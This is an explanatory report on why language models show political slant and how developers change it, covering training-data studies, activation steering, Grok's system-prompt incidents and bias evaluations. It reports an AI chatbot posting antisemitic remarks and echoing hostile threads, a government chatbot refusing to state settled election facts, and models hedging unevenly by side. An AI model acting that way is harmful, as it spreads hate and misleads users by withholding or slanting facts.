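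*The Political Preferences of LLMs* describes a similar experiment with GPT-3.5 that used example answers and published writing instead of preference pairs. Training on about 34,000 passages, including text from The Atlantic and The New Yorker, produced LeftWingGPT, and training on about 32,000, including text from National Review, produced RightWingGPT. Both models' scores on the orientation tests shifted in the intended direction.

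These experiments prove that fine-tuning is enough to produce a lean, but not that it produced the lean in commercial chatbots. Feng and colleagues had already shown that continued pretraining can also move models in either direction, so showing that fine-tuning works doesn't rule out pretraining as the cause. And since fine-tuning can move models in either direction, its effectiveness doesn't explain why so many companies' models lean the same way.

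Left-leaning content is also much more diluted in ordinary fine-tuning data. OLMo 3's preference data include more left-leaning documents than PoliTune's left-leaning dataset has pairs, but these documents make up less than 2% of the total, and nobody selected them to push the model left. To show that these documents cause the model's lean, researchers would have to remove them, repeat the training, and find that the lean shrank.

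### Four proposed causes

In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) propose four overlapping causes for the lean they found in most of the seven chatbots they studied: liberal-leaning training text, feedback from human raters, the dominance of liberal ideas in academic ethics, and fine-tuning for safety. They didn't test these causes separately.

The study's direct evidence on fine-tuning comes from one pair of models, the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Across 12 political scales, the fine-tuned version was 11% more liberal on average, but results varied widely. It moved left by 95% of the range on a scale of sexist attitudes and right by 33% on a scale of racial empathy. Without the sexism scale, the average shift falls to about 3%. The base model strongly agreed with every sexist statement but gave the most liberal possible answers on another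 scale, which looks more like trouble answering questionnaires than a political position.

Neuman and colleagues also asked the seven chatbots to estimate how much fine-tuning had changed their answers. The estimates averaged 11% as well, and the researchers treat the match as support. But they acknowledge that the models have no record of what each training stage did, so the chatbots may only have repeated a common theory about themselves.

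The explanation from training text has the best support of the four, because researchers have counted more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in several corpora. The explanation from academic ethics is harder to assess. It is partly a more specific version of the first, since academic ethics would mostly reach models through training text, and Neuman and colleagues don't measure how much of that text is academic ethics. They argue that the universal principles of academic ethics fit liberal concerns about care and fairness, but a libertarian case against taxation can rest on equally universal principles.

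Human raters may well contribute to the slant, but it can arise without them, since the truth-trained reward models leaned left without any human preference data. Neuman and colleagues argue that raters follow guidelines from Western organisations and reward inclusive language, but give no data on the raters' choices.

The evidence on safety training is mixed. Rules against harm might explain Llama's large shifts on sexism and authoritarianism. But the ordinary reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested leaned more than twice as far left on climate change and animal rights as on LGBTQ+ rights or immigration, the topics where such rules should matter most.

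## Why the cause of a given slant is still uncertain

Several pretraining datasets contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and fine-tuning moves most models further left. These findings don't show how much of a finished chatbot's slant comes from pretraining, fine-tuning or something else. At least five explanations are still plausible, and more than one may be true. They make partly different predictions about base models, larger models, other languages and models from different companies.

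### Five explanations and what they predict

If left-leaning pretraining text is the cause, base models should already lean left. Larger models predict text better, so their slant should match the corpus more closely. The slant should vary between languages, because different people write Turkish and English web pages. Models from different companies should have similar slants, since developers collect much of the same text.

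If the fine-tuning data and raters cause the slant, base models should show none. Companies hire different raters and write different rules, so their models should differ in slant, unless the companies train them on each other's answers. The slant should also be weaker in languages with little fine-tuning data. It is unclear how it should change with model size, because large models may learn raters' preferences more thoroughly, but developers may also fine-tune them differently.

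Training for truthfulness could also produce a lean, as results from reward models trained only on facts suggest. If it does, base models should lean little, and larger models, which have learned more facts, should lean further. Models from different companies should have similar slants, because all the companies want accuracy. The slant should also stay the same when a question is asked in another language, because the facts don't change.

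The slant may also come from the character developers give the assistant. They train models to sound knowledgeable, polite and concerned about harm. If people who write like that tend to be liberal, a model that learns to write like them may also learn their politics, even if raters never prefer left-wing answers. If this explanation is right, a base model should lean left only when the preceding text suggests such a character. Larger models should imitate that character more convincingly, and companies that want the same sort of assistant should get the same slant. In another language, the model should lean the way educated speakers of that language do, which may not be left.

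The tests themselves could also create part of the measured slant. A base model that guesses should score near the centre, and so should a small model that misunderstands many questions, which would make the slant seem to grow with model size. If the tests do create part of the slant, translating a test would shift a model's score, and models from different companies would lean the same way as each other on one test but share a different lean on another.

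### Larger models lean further left

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave several open models the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for a German federal election. They measured how much each model agreed with the five parties in parliament, converted that agreement into hypothetical seats, and averaged the seats' positions on a scale from −1 (the Left Party) to 1 (the far-right AfD). Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 9% left of centre, models with 32 billion scored 14%, and larger models scored 22%.

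The scale follows the seating order in parliament, which puts the Greens exactly in the middle, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would score zero. The size groups also differ in model family and training, since the largest models were all Llamas and the two with 32 billion parameters were trained to reason at length before answering.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison, between large and small models within the same family. They gave the Political Compass to seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse families, in 14 languages and with 11 wordings of the instructions. In each family, the larger models were generally further left and more libertarian. The small Aya model's scores were spread around the centre, while the large one's formed a tight left-libertarian cluster in nearly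 every language. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were partial exceptions.

Guessing doesn't easily explain this result. If small models looked centrist only because they couldn't answer properly, they should have given more invalid answers than large ones. But the large Aya model gave more invalid answers than the small one in Czech, German, French and Persian, and the Qwen models, large and small, answered almost every question. Guessing may still have played some part, because a model can give a valid answer to a question it has misunderstood.

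Nearly every explanation predicts a larger lean in larger models, so finding this pattern does little to tell the explanations apart. If the pattern has an 80% chance under one explanation and a 50% chance under another, observing it raises the odds of the first over the second by a factor of only 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Gurgurov and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models. Testing base models of several sizes would be more useful. If pretraining text is the cause, the lean should grow with size in base models too, whereas the truthfulness and character explanations predict growth mainly in finished assistants.

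### The language of the prompt

English prompts produced some of the most left-libertarian scores in nearly all the models that Gurgurov and colleagues tested. Pretraining could explain this if English text on the web leans further left than text in other languages, but fine-tuning could explain it equally well if most fine-tuning data is in English. The difference was small in the German study, where the models averaged 15.0% left of centre in English and 13.5% in German.

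*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, published 30 November 2026) compared the effects of language, model and topic. The researchers had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, they collected ten passages for a position, such as support for environmental policies, ten against it, and ten with no requested side. They trained a simple classifier to tell the passages for the position from those against it, then used it to place the passages with no requested side between the two. They call the average placement the neutral point.

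Model, language and topic together explained only 12% of the variation between neutral passages. Language accounted for 62% of that 12%, topic for 26% and model for 12%. Language therefore explained about five times as much as the choice of model, but only about 7% of all the variation. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, and no language was more conservative across all topics.

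The models also varied in similar ways across languages and topics. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh's variation with a correlation of 0.61. One company's raters couldn't produce this similarity across models. Web text in each language could, because every developer collects it, but so could the prompts, because all 11 models received the same translations. Swapping one word for a near-synonym, such as "regarding" for "about", moved the neutral point by 0.163 on the study's scale, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Because swapping a synonym had a larger effect than changing the model, the translator's choice of words could account for a good part of the language effect.

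The neutral point in these results is a position between two arguments that the same model wrote. It can move because the Thai case for immigration is more extreme than the English one, even if the neutral passages have the same content. The results therefore don't establish that models are more left-wing in some languages than in others. Amayuelas and colleagues also checked whether the pattern followed known cultural differences and found no match beyond chance. A match would be expected if models simply absorbed the opinions of each language's speakers.

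The fivefold ratio doesn't hold everywhere either. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had two American and two Chinese models write in English and Chinese about 60 issues, half concerning the United States and half China. They compared the distributions of positions across texts, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. Changing the language produced an average difference of 0.0663, only about a fifth more than the 0.0559 produced by changing the models' country of origin. Language tended to matter more on Chinese issues, and origin on American ones.

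On Chinese issues, Llama 3.3 wrote wholly favourable texts 7.0% of the time in English and 16.7% in Chinese. Meta is unlikely to have trained it to do that, so the cause is more likely the Chinese text it learned from. That would fit the effect of state media that Waight and colleagues found. DeepSeek-V3's share rose more, from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese. Its developers may have added to the effect on purpose, or their Chinese data may have contained more favourable text.

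*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that eight models rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English. Both studies are good evidence that a model's politics can depend on the language of the prompt. But, as with the effect of state media, favouring a government isn't the same as leaning left.

### Similar slants from different companies

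In the German study, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and the American model s1 differed by only 1.8 percentage points, and Exler and colleagues conclude that a model's origin is unlikely to matter. But s1 is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the comparison is a poor test of whether American and Chinese pretraining lead to different slants.

Amayuelas and colleagues also used another model to grade 12,318 pairs of requests, one for each side of a topic. It rated the help as unequal in 14.5% of the pairs. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. When the help was unequal, the side in favour got the better text 11.5 times as often as the side against. Being in favour usually means being on the left on those three topics, but on others in the study it meant supporting national identity or defence operations. A general reluctance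 to argue against things could therefore produce the same imbalance, and every model in the Swedish writing tests showed that kind of reluctance.

Models from different companies could have similar slants because the companies use the same web text, want the same kind of assistant, or train on answers from each other's models. A developer's choices can still set a model apart. In tests by Alali and colleagues, for example, a version of Grok held its positions more firmly under prompting than the other models did.

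Some evidence supports the educated, considerate character in particular. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which preference-trained models agreed most with liberal, well-educated, high-income people. A simple preference for left-wing economics wouldn't predict the high incomes. But educated people also write a large share of the web, and the reward models that Elle tested matched less-educated Southerners best. A more direct test would give a base model non-political conversations with either a considerate, educated speaker or a blunt, uneducated one, then ask it the same political questions after each.

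The table compares each explanation's predictions with the results so far. The words in brackets show how well the evidence fits each prediction, but a good fit does not prove the explanation.

| Explanation | Base models | Larger models | Other languages | Different companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Lean left (partly) | Lean further (yes) | Vary with the text (partly) | Lean alike (mostly) |
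| Fine-tuning data and raters | No lean (partly) | No firm prediction | Weaker lean where data is scarce (unclear) | Differ (mostly not) |
| Truthfulness | Little lean (partly) | Lean further (yes) | Same slant (no) | Lean alike (mostly) |
| Assistant character | Lean only in that role (untested) | Lean further (yes) | Follow educated speakers (unclear) | Lean alike (mostly) |
| Tests | Score near the centre (often) | Lean further (yes) | Shift with translation (possible) | Agree on one test, not the next (partly) |

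Truthfulness is the weakest complete explanation, because models' answers change with the language of the question even though the facts don't. It could still contribute to the slant on topics with well-established facts. Pretraining text is at least partly consistent with most columns, but most base models lean too little for it to be the only cause of the slant in finished assistants. The base-model column would be the most useful for telling the explanations apart if base models were better at answering questionnaires.

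### Political directions inside a model

Researchers can also skip the questionnaire and look at a model's internal activity. While a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers for each token. A *linear probe* gives every number a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the model's internal numbers. The researchers choose the weights so that the score predicts something they already know, such as a speaker's party. The weights define a direction in the space of possible internal states.

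Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three chat models to write statements as each of 552 American politicians. Probes on the models' internal activity predicted each politician's position on a liberal-conservative scale based on their voting record, with a correlation of about 0.85 for politicians not used to fit the probes. The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets that the models imitated, so they had picked up more than politicians' names.

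In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fitted probes to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the layer 18 probe ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64% of the time. The two percentages measure different tasks, but the gap suggests that a model can contain more political information than its answers show.

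Directions can also change what a model writes. If w is a direction of length 1 and x is the model's internal state, researchers can push the state along the direction or remove that component altogether:

push: x′ = x + αw

remove: x′ = x − (w·x)w

The number α sets how strongly the model is pushed left or right. Tam had the model complete the sentence "Medicare for All would". When pushed left, it called the policy "more equitable and effective". When pushed right, it called it "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase to a real congressman, but Tam could not trace the quotation. Completions of prompts about cars and home energy hardly changed. In Gurgurov and colleagues' experiments, directions found in English text also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the model's politics in those languages can't be wholly separate from its politics in English.

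If the direction were the only source of the slant, removing it should have produced neutral text. It did for a prompt about Bernie Sanders, but the completion on Medicare for All was still conservative, and the one on repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the slant may be spread across the model, that one direction may not capture all of it, or that later layers may restore what was removed at layer 18.

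None of this shows what created the direction. A model trained on equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text would probably still learn a political direction, because telling a Democrat's speech from a Republican's would help it predict the next word. The direction shows that the model can distinguish the two sides, but the slant depends on where the model's default answers fall along that direction. Pretraining, raters or a change of character could each have shifted those answers.

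Tam proposes comparing the internal activity of base and fine-tuned models to find the stage at which the slant enters. This would narrow the search but wouldn't identify the example answers or raters responsible. A direction in this activity can also mix politics with other things. When asked for good places to move to, Tam's model recommended Austin and Portland when pushed left and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right, which may have as much to do with city life and house prices as with party. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, warn that measuring politics on a single axis can confuse separate concepts in this way. Zhang, in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, notes that it is still unclear how such internal representations contribute to a model's decisions.

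A full account of how a model works might settle some of this, but research teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have turned to more immediate goals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely, partly because safety work on current models needs interpretability now and partly because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic's new priorities do include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and the same tools might one day help with political slant.

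### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could settle what causes a given slant by training several models that differ only in the political balance of their data. One model would get ordinary data throughout. Each of the others would get politically balanced data at one stage: pretraining text, example answers or preference data. The researchers would then test all the models in several languages, with essays as well as questionnaires.

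Balancing the training data by deleting left-leaning documents could also change which topics it covers. In the sample of OLMo 3's main corpus, removing about 44% of the left-leaning documents would make the two sides equal and shrink the corpus by less than 2%. But if most of the deleted documents were about climate change, the training data would also contain less information about the climate. The researchers would have to keep topics, length and quality the same. They would also need to train each version more than once, because chance in training can produce different models from the same data.

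If balancing the pretraining text removed most of the lean, that text would be a major cause. If a model trained on balanced data at every stage still leaned left, the possible causes would be truthfulness, the assistant's character and the tests. Researchers could then vary those, for example by training another assistant on the same balanced data to be blunt instead of considerate.

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computing needed to train a model. Tam's final analysis took a little over 50 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one specialised chip). Meta reports using 1.46 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam studied. Small models need less computing, but if slant grows with size, they may not show what happens in large ones. Rebalancing only the fine-tuning data would also take much less, since every version could start from the same pretrained model.

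The stages may also interact. Suppose the finished models get these stance scores, where higher numbers mean a more consistent left lean:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Balanced fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining text | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Balanced pretraining text | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Balancing the pretraining text lowers the score by 0.10 if fine-tuning stays as it was, but by 0.20 if fine-tuning is already balanced. Researchers could therefore correctly attribute either a quarter or half of the lean to pretraining, depending on which stage they change first. To detect such interactions, they would need to train a model on every combination of ordinary and balanced data at the three stages, or 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 models. For models the size of Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining all eight separately would take nearly 12 million GPU-hours in total.

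Companies keep their training data secret, which limits what outsiders can do even with enough money. Amayuelas and colleagues could not trace the language effects they found to a source because they had no access to the models' training data. Outsiders can run the experiment on an open model such as OLMo 3, but only the companies can run it on the data behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Nobody appears to have published a version that covers every stage.

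The hardest problem may be deciding what counts as a balanced corpus. If a classifier labels polite refusals of racist jokes as left-wing, researchers would remove those refusals or add right-wing replies to offset them. If it labels climate science as left-wing, balancing the corpus could mean adding false claims about the climate. Two teams that label the data differently could both run the experiment carefully and reach different conclusions about the same model.

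### A general lean and a single answer

Even a perfect experiment would explain a model's average tendency better than it would explain any particular reply. In the study of 16 languages, 88% of the variation was between passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute this to the wording of each prompt, including the genre and the aspect of the topic it asked for. But their further analysis found that the prompts account for at most 45% of that variation, so some of the rest may be error in scoring single passages. Whatever the cause, one reply can't be predicted with much confidence from the model, language and topic alone.

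Suppose a model recommends nationalising the railways in 60% of its answers, and an otherwise identical model with balanced pretraining text does so in 50%. The first model's text has raised the overall rate by ten percentage points. But the chance that balanced text would have prevented any one such recommendation is only 10 in 60, or one in six, assuming it never leads to a recommendation that the first model would not have made. The user might have got the same answer because of a loaded question, an earlier message or chance, so checking the conversation would usually explain that one reply better than studying the training data.

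## Changing a model's slant and checking the result

Developers can change a model's slant without knowing what caused it. They can rewrite the system prompt, stop the model from answering certain questions, fine-tune it again, or change its training data. The later options alter more of the model and usually cost more. None of the four guarantees a more neutral model, and some have made a model worse.

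### What xAI's instructions did to Grok

A new system prompt needs no training and takes effect for every user at once. xAI has changed Grok's politics this way several times, sometimes unintentionally. In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and reversed the change. In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts and review future changes.

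In June, Grok wrote that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Around the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

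On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, named Hitler as the person best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok offline that evening.

xAI's explanation differs from the many accounts that blame the "politically incorrect" line. The company said that an update late on 7 July had mistakenly restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). xAI then experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it blamed three, which told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep it engaging. xAI said that together these led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had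 already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

xAI had an interest in blaming a stray update rather than a line it had just added deliberately. Still, the mechanism is plausible. A model that has to sound human and match a hostile thread becomes more likely to adopt the persona of the people posting there. None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, so someone reading them in advance could easily have missed the danger.

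The New York Times tried to measure the political effect of the prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, over half the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quotes.

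These counts are weaker evidence of an overall shift than they seem. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to the right and 14 to the left would still occur about three times in ten. The counts also don't measure how far each answer moved.

When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The best evidence that the instructions mattered comes from a business version of Grok that runs without them. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that this version answered the same questions much more neutrally, roughly as ChatGPT or Gemini would.

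Instructions seem to be better at changing a single answer than a model's overall slant. After Grok answered that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates (WUSF (2025)). But the instructions that moved Grok's answers right on economics didn't stop them from moving left on abortion, and an instruction about tone may have helped lead it to praise Hitler.

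Publishing the system prompt doesn't reveal everything that steers a model, either. In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering some political questions, but not most (SpaceDaily). Convovo's requests to Grok in October 2026 also contained text that Convovo could not see.

On several recent tests, Grok is to the right of its main competitors. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models choose between US policy proposals and placed the models on a scale with simulated American politicians. Grok 4.3 scored +3.0, between Tulsi Gabbard at −1.0 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0. Convovo's forced-choice test also put Grok to the right of GPT. But Grok 4.3 split nearly evenly in the Washington Post's test, which is a reason not to treat any one result as its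 fixed position.

### Withholding an answer and balancing one

Developers can also limit the topics a model will discuss, which takes little more effort than rewriting the prompt. The ChatGPT app, for example, refuses to recommend a candidate. This is easy to defend because any recommendation would favour somebody, but the case for a limit is weaker when it also covers plain facts.

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about government services that runs on Gemini and Grok. When asked that day about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome, which contradicts Trump. The next day it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls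 back from debunking Trump* (2026).

The change was inconsistent. In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) reports that on the morning of 30 September the bot refused to say who won the 2020 election, while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By the time the article came out that day, Lotz was getting the answer again. The administration may have changed the instructions. The question may also have been so close to the model's threshold for "too political" that chance decided the reply, or Gemini and Grok may have handled it differently. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the configuration.

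The chatbot kept correcting Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, so the refusals did not cover all of Trump's claims.

Balance makes sense for questions that depend on values, such as whether voters should have to show identification, where a fair answer gives each side's best arguments. The winner of the 2020 election is a matter of record, so refusing to say who won isn't balance. A refusal treats every user alike, but it helps whoever the answer would have contradicted. Giving equal space to the claim that Trump won would be worse, because it would make a false claim look respectable.

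A tester can check whether a chatbot's refusals favour one side by asking it about two lists of well-established facts, one awkward for each party. If it declines to discuss 20 of the 50 facts that embarrass Republicans but only 5 of the 50 that embarrass Democrats, it is slanted, even if everything it does say is true.

### Training a model to be consistent

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters but not much data. Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, used about 1,000 prompts to retrain Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They targeted what they call covert bias. For example, a model that never states an opinion may still criticise Christianity at length but hedge when given the same request about Islam.

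They began with 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce. For every pair, the models had to describe each subject as good, bad, right and wrong, in five kinds of request. That makes 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of replies. A judge model then gave two scores:

- *Sentiment Consistency* measures whether the two replies in a pair use similar rhetoric. The judge looks for 38 techniques, such as loaded words, selective caveats and demanding more proof from one side.
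- *Helpfulness Consistency* measures how fully each reply does what the user asked.

The researchers use both measures because a model can score well on one and badly on the other. If it hedges every reply, its replies to paired prompts match but aren't very helpful. A model that writes propaganda for whichever side the user names is helpful, but each reply is one-sided.

For training, the researchers took topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and used a model to pick roughly 500 with clear left-wing and right-wing positions. They wrote two sets of 500 prompts. The first set asked the model to say how good or bad something was, and fuller answers earned more reward. The second set used open requests such as "Tell me about labour unions". Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written two sample answers to each of these requests, one with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing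 spin. Gemini then scored where the trained model's answer fell between the two samples and how useful it was, and the reward was the product of these two scores.

| Answer to an open request | Balance | Usefulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and informative | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Mildly slanted and informative | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and informative | 1 | 3 | 3 |
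| Balanced but useless | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores matters because adding them would have given the useless answer 4 points, as many as the strongly slanted one, and would have tied the evasive answer with the mildly slanted one.

The training made the answers that earned more reward more probable. GPT-5.5, which had no part in the training, then judged the results.

| Model | Sentiment | Helpfulness | Average |
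|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's neutrality prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% |

The small retrained model outscored every commercial model tested, and it still ranked first with three other judges. One of the five kinds of request was also in the training set, which could have inflated the result, but Sentiment Consistency also rose by at least 30 points on each of the other four. On Anthropic's separate set of paired prompts, the model's even-handedness score rose from 82% to 98%.

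The model's policy preferences moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on the scale of politicians, where Biden scores −9.4. So the training made its rhetoric more even and reduced its lean without removing it.

The system prompt that Anthropic uses for even-handedness did much less. It made Claude's replies more alike in tone but less helpful by about the same amount. The loss may partly reflect what this test rewards, since readers in the study by Westwood and colleagues had preferred answers written under a neutral instruction. On this test, giving both sides to a user who asks why unions are bad counts as a poor answer, though Anthropic may want Claude to answer that way.

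The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is also misleading, because the score is an average over individual replies. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that was half-helpful to everyone. The test on Anthropic's paired prompts is better evidence that the retrained model treats both sides alike.

The pairings are also disputable. They match empathy with logic, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. A model that praises both men with equal warmth gets the top score. Some people would call that fair, but others would say the two men are not equivalent.

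The sample answers have a similar problem. "Balanced" means halfway between two texts that Gemini wrote, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that any asymmetry between them would carry over to the trained model. On a factual question, the halfway point could be wrong. The topics also come from American and Western politics, and every test used a single exchange.

Anthropic fine-tunes Claude for neutrality by rewarding answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and another is to respect traditional values alongside progressive views. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* takes the second trait as a sign that Anthropic is adapting Claude to current US political demands. Anthropic says it has trained on such traits since early 2024, before Trump returned to office,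 which weakens that claim.

### Changing the data

Changing the pretraining data is the most expensive option, because the developer has to repeat much of the training. Musk turned to it after the July posts. He wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He promised a better base for the next version. The next day he described a vast mountain of left-wing nonsense on the internet and a much smaller right-wing one (Maginative). The corpora that Ceron and colleagues sampled did contain more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, but only by about two to one.

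Training text chosen for its politics can also be less accurate. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke doesn't exist and that Covid vaccines killed millions of people. xAI may not have used these replies, but a developer who did would move the model right partly by training it on false claims.

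It's hard to tell how new data affected Grok's slant, since later versions also had new fine-tuning and new instructions. The effect of a balanced pretraining corpus also might not last through later stages of training. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a brand preference they had planted in pretraining data. Left-leaning fine-tuning data could likewise bring back a slant that the developer had removed by balancing the corpus.

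### Companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025, but they define bias differently. OpenAI looks for bias within a single reply, while Anthropic checks whether both sides get equal help, so the same chatbot could do badly on one test and well on the other.

OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, scoring replies from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models, the worst of which were o3 at 0.138 and GPT-4o at 0.107. Emotionally charged liberal questions pulled the models further from neutrality than charged conservative ones did. The test left out web search, which seems to have greatly affected Convovo's results for Grok.

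OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes responses that have nothing to do with politics, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 200 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses could be as much as 2% of the political ones. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* argues that the test is about preventing ChatGPT from validating users' opinions rather than about seeking the truth.

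Anthropic tested six models in November 2025. Phan and colleagues later ran newer models on the same public prompts.

| Developer | Anthropic's test, 2025 | Phan and colleagues' test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the graders and settings differed. Anthropic ran Grok 4 with its system prompt, and found that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores. Changes of five or six points may therefore mean little. Grok's fall of 43 points is harder to explain this way, though the settings could account for part of it.

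Later official results are less detailed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, summarises their behaviour on bias and integrity as similar to that of Anthropic's previous models.

Scores don't always improve with new releases, so a fix that worked in one version may be gone in the next. On the average of Phan and colleagues' two measures, GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 43.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.2%. Grok's score fell from 67.5% in version 4.1 Fast to 48.4% in version 4.3.

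### The federal order on neutral AI

The US government has made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires these models to be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and to be nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

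The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum requires agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and model or system cards. Agencies must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. The order allows a vendor to comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and it discourages agencies from demanding a model's parameters.

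The case for the order is that any buyer may set standards for what it buys, and that officials shouldn't rely on a tool with hidden politics. The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and those images were indeed inaccurate. The order also relies more on disclosure than on a required score, which leaves companies some freedom in how they comply.

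Critics object that the order's term "ideological dogmas" is vague and that its only example comes from the left. A company that wants federal contracts might therefore shift its model to the right to be safe. The order covers only federal purchases, but a company that sells one model to everybody might change it for everybody. There is some sign of that pressure. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic advertised Claude's neutrality while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

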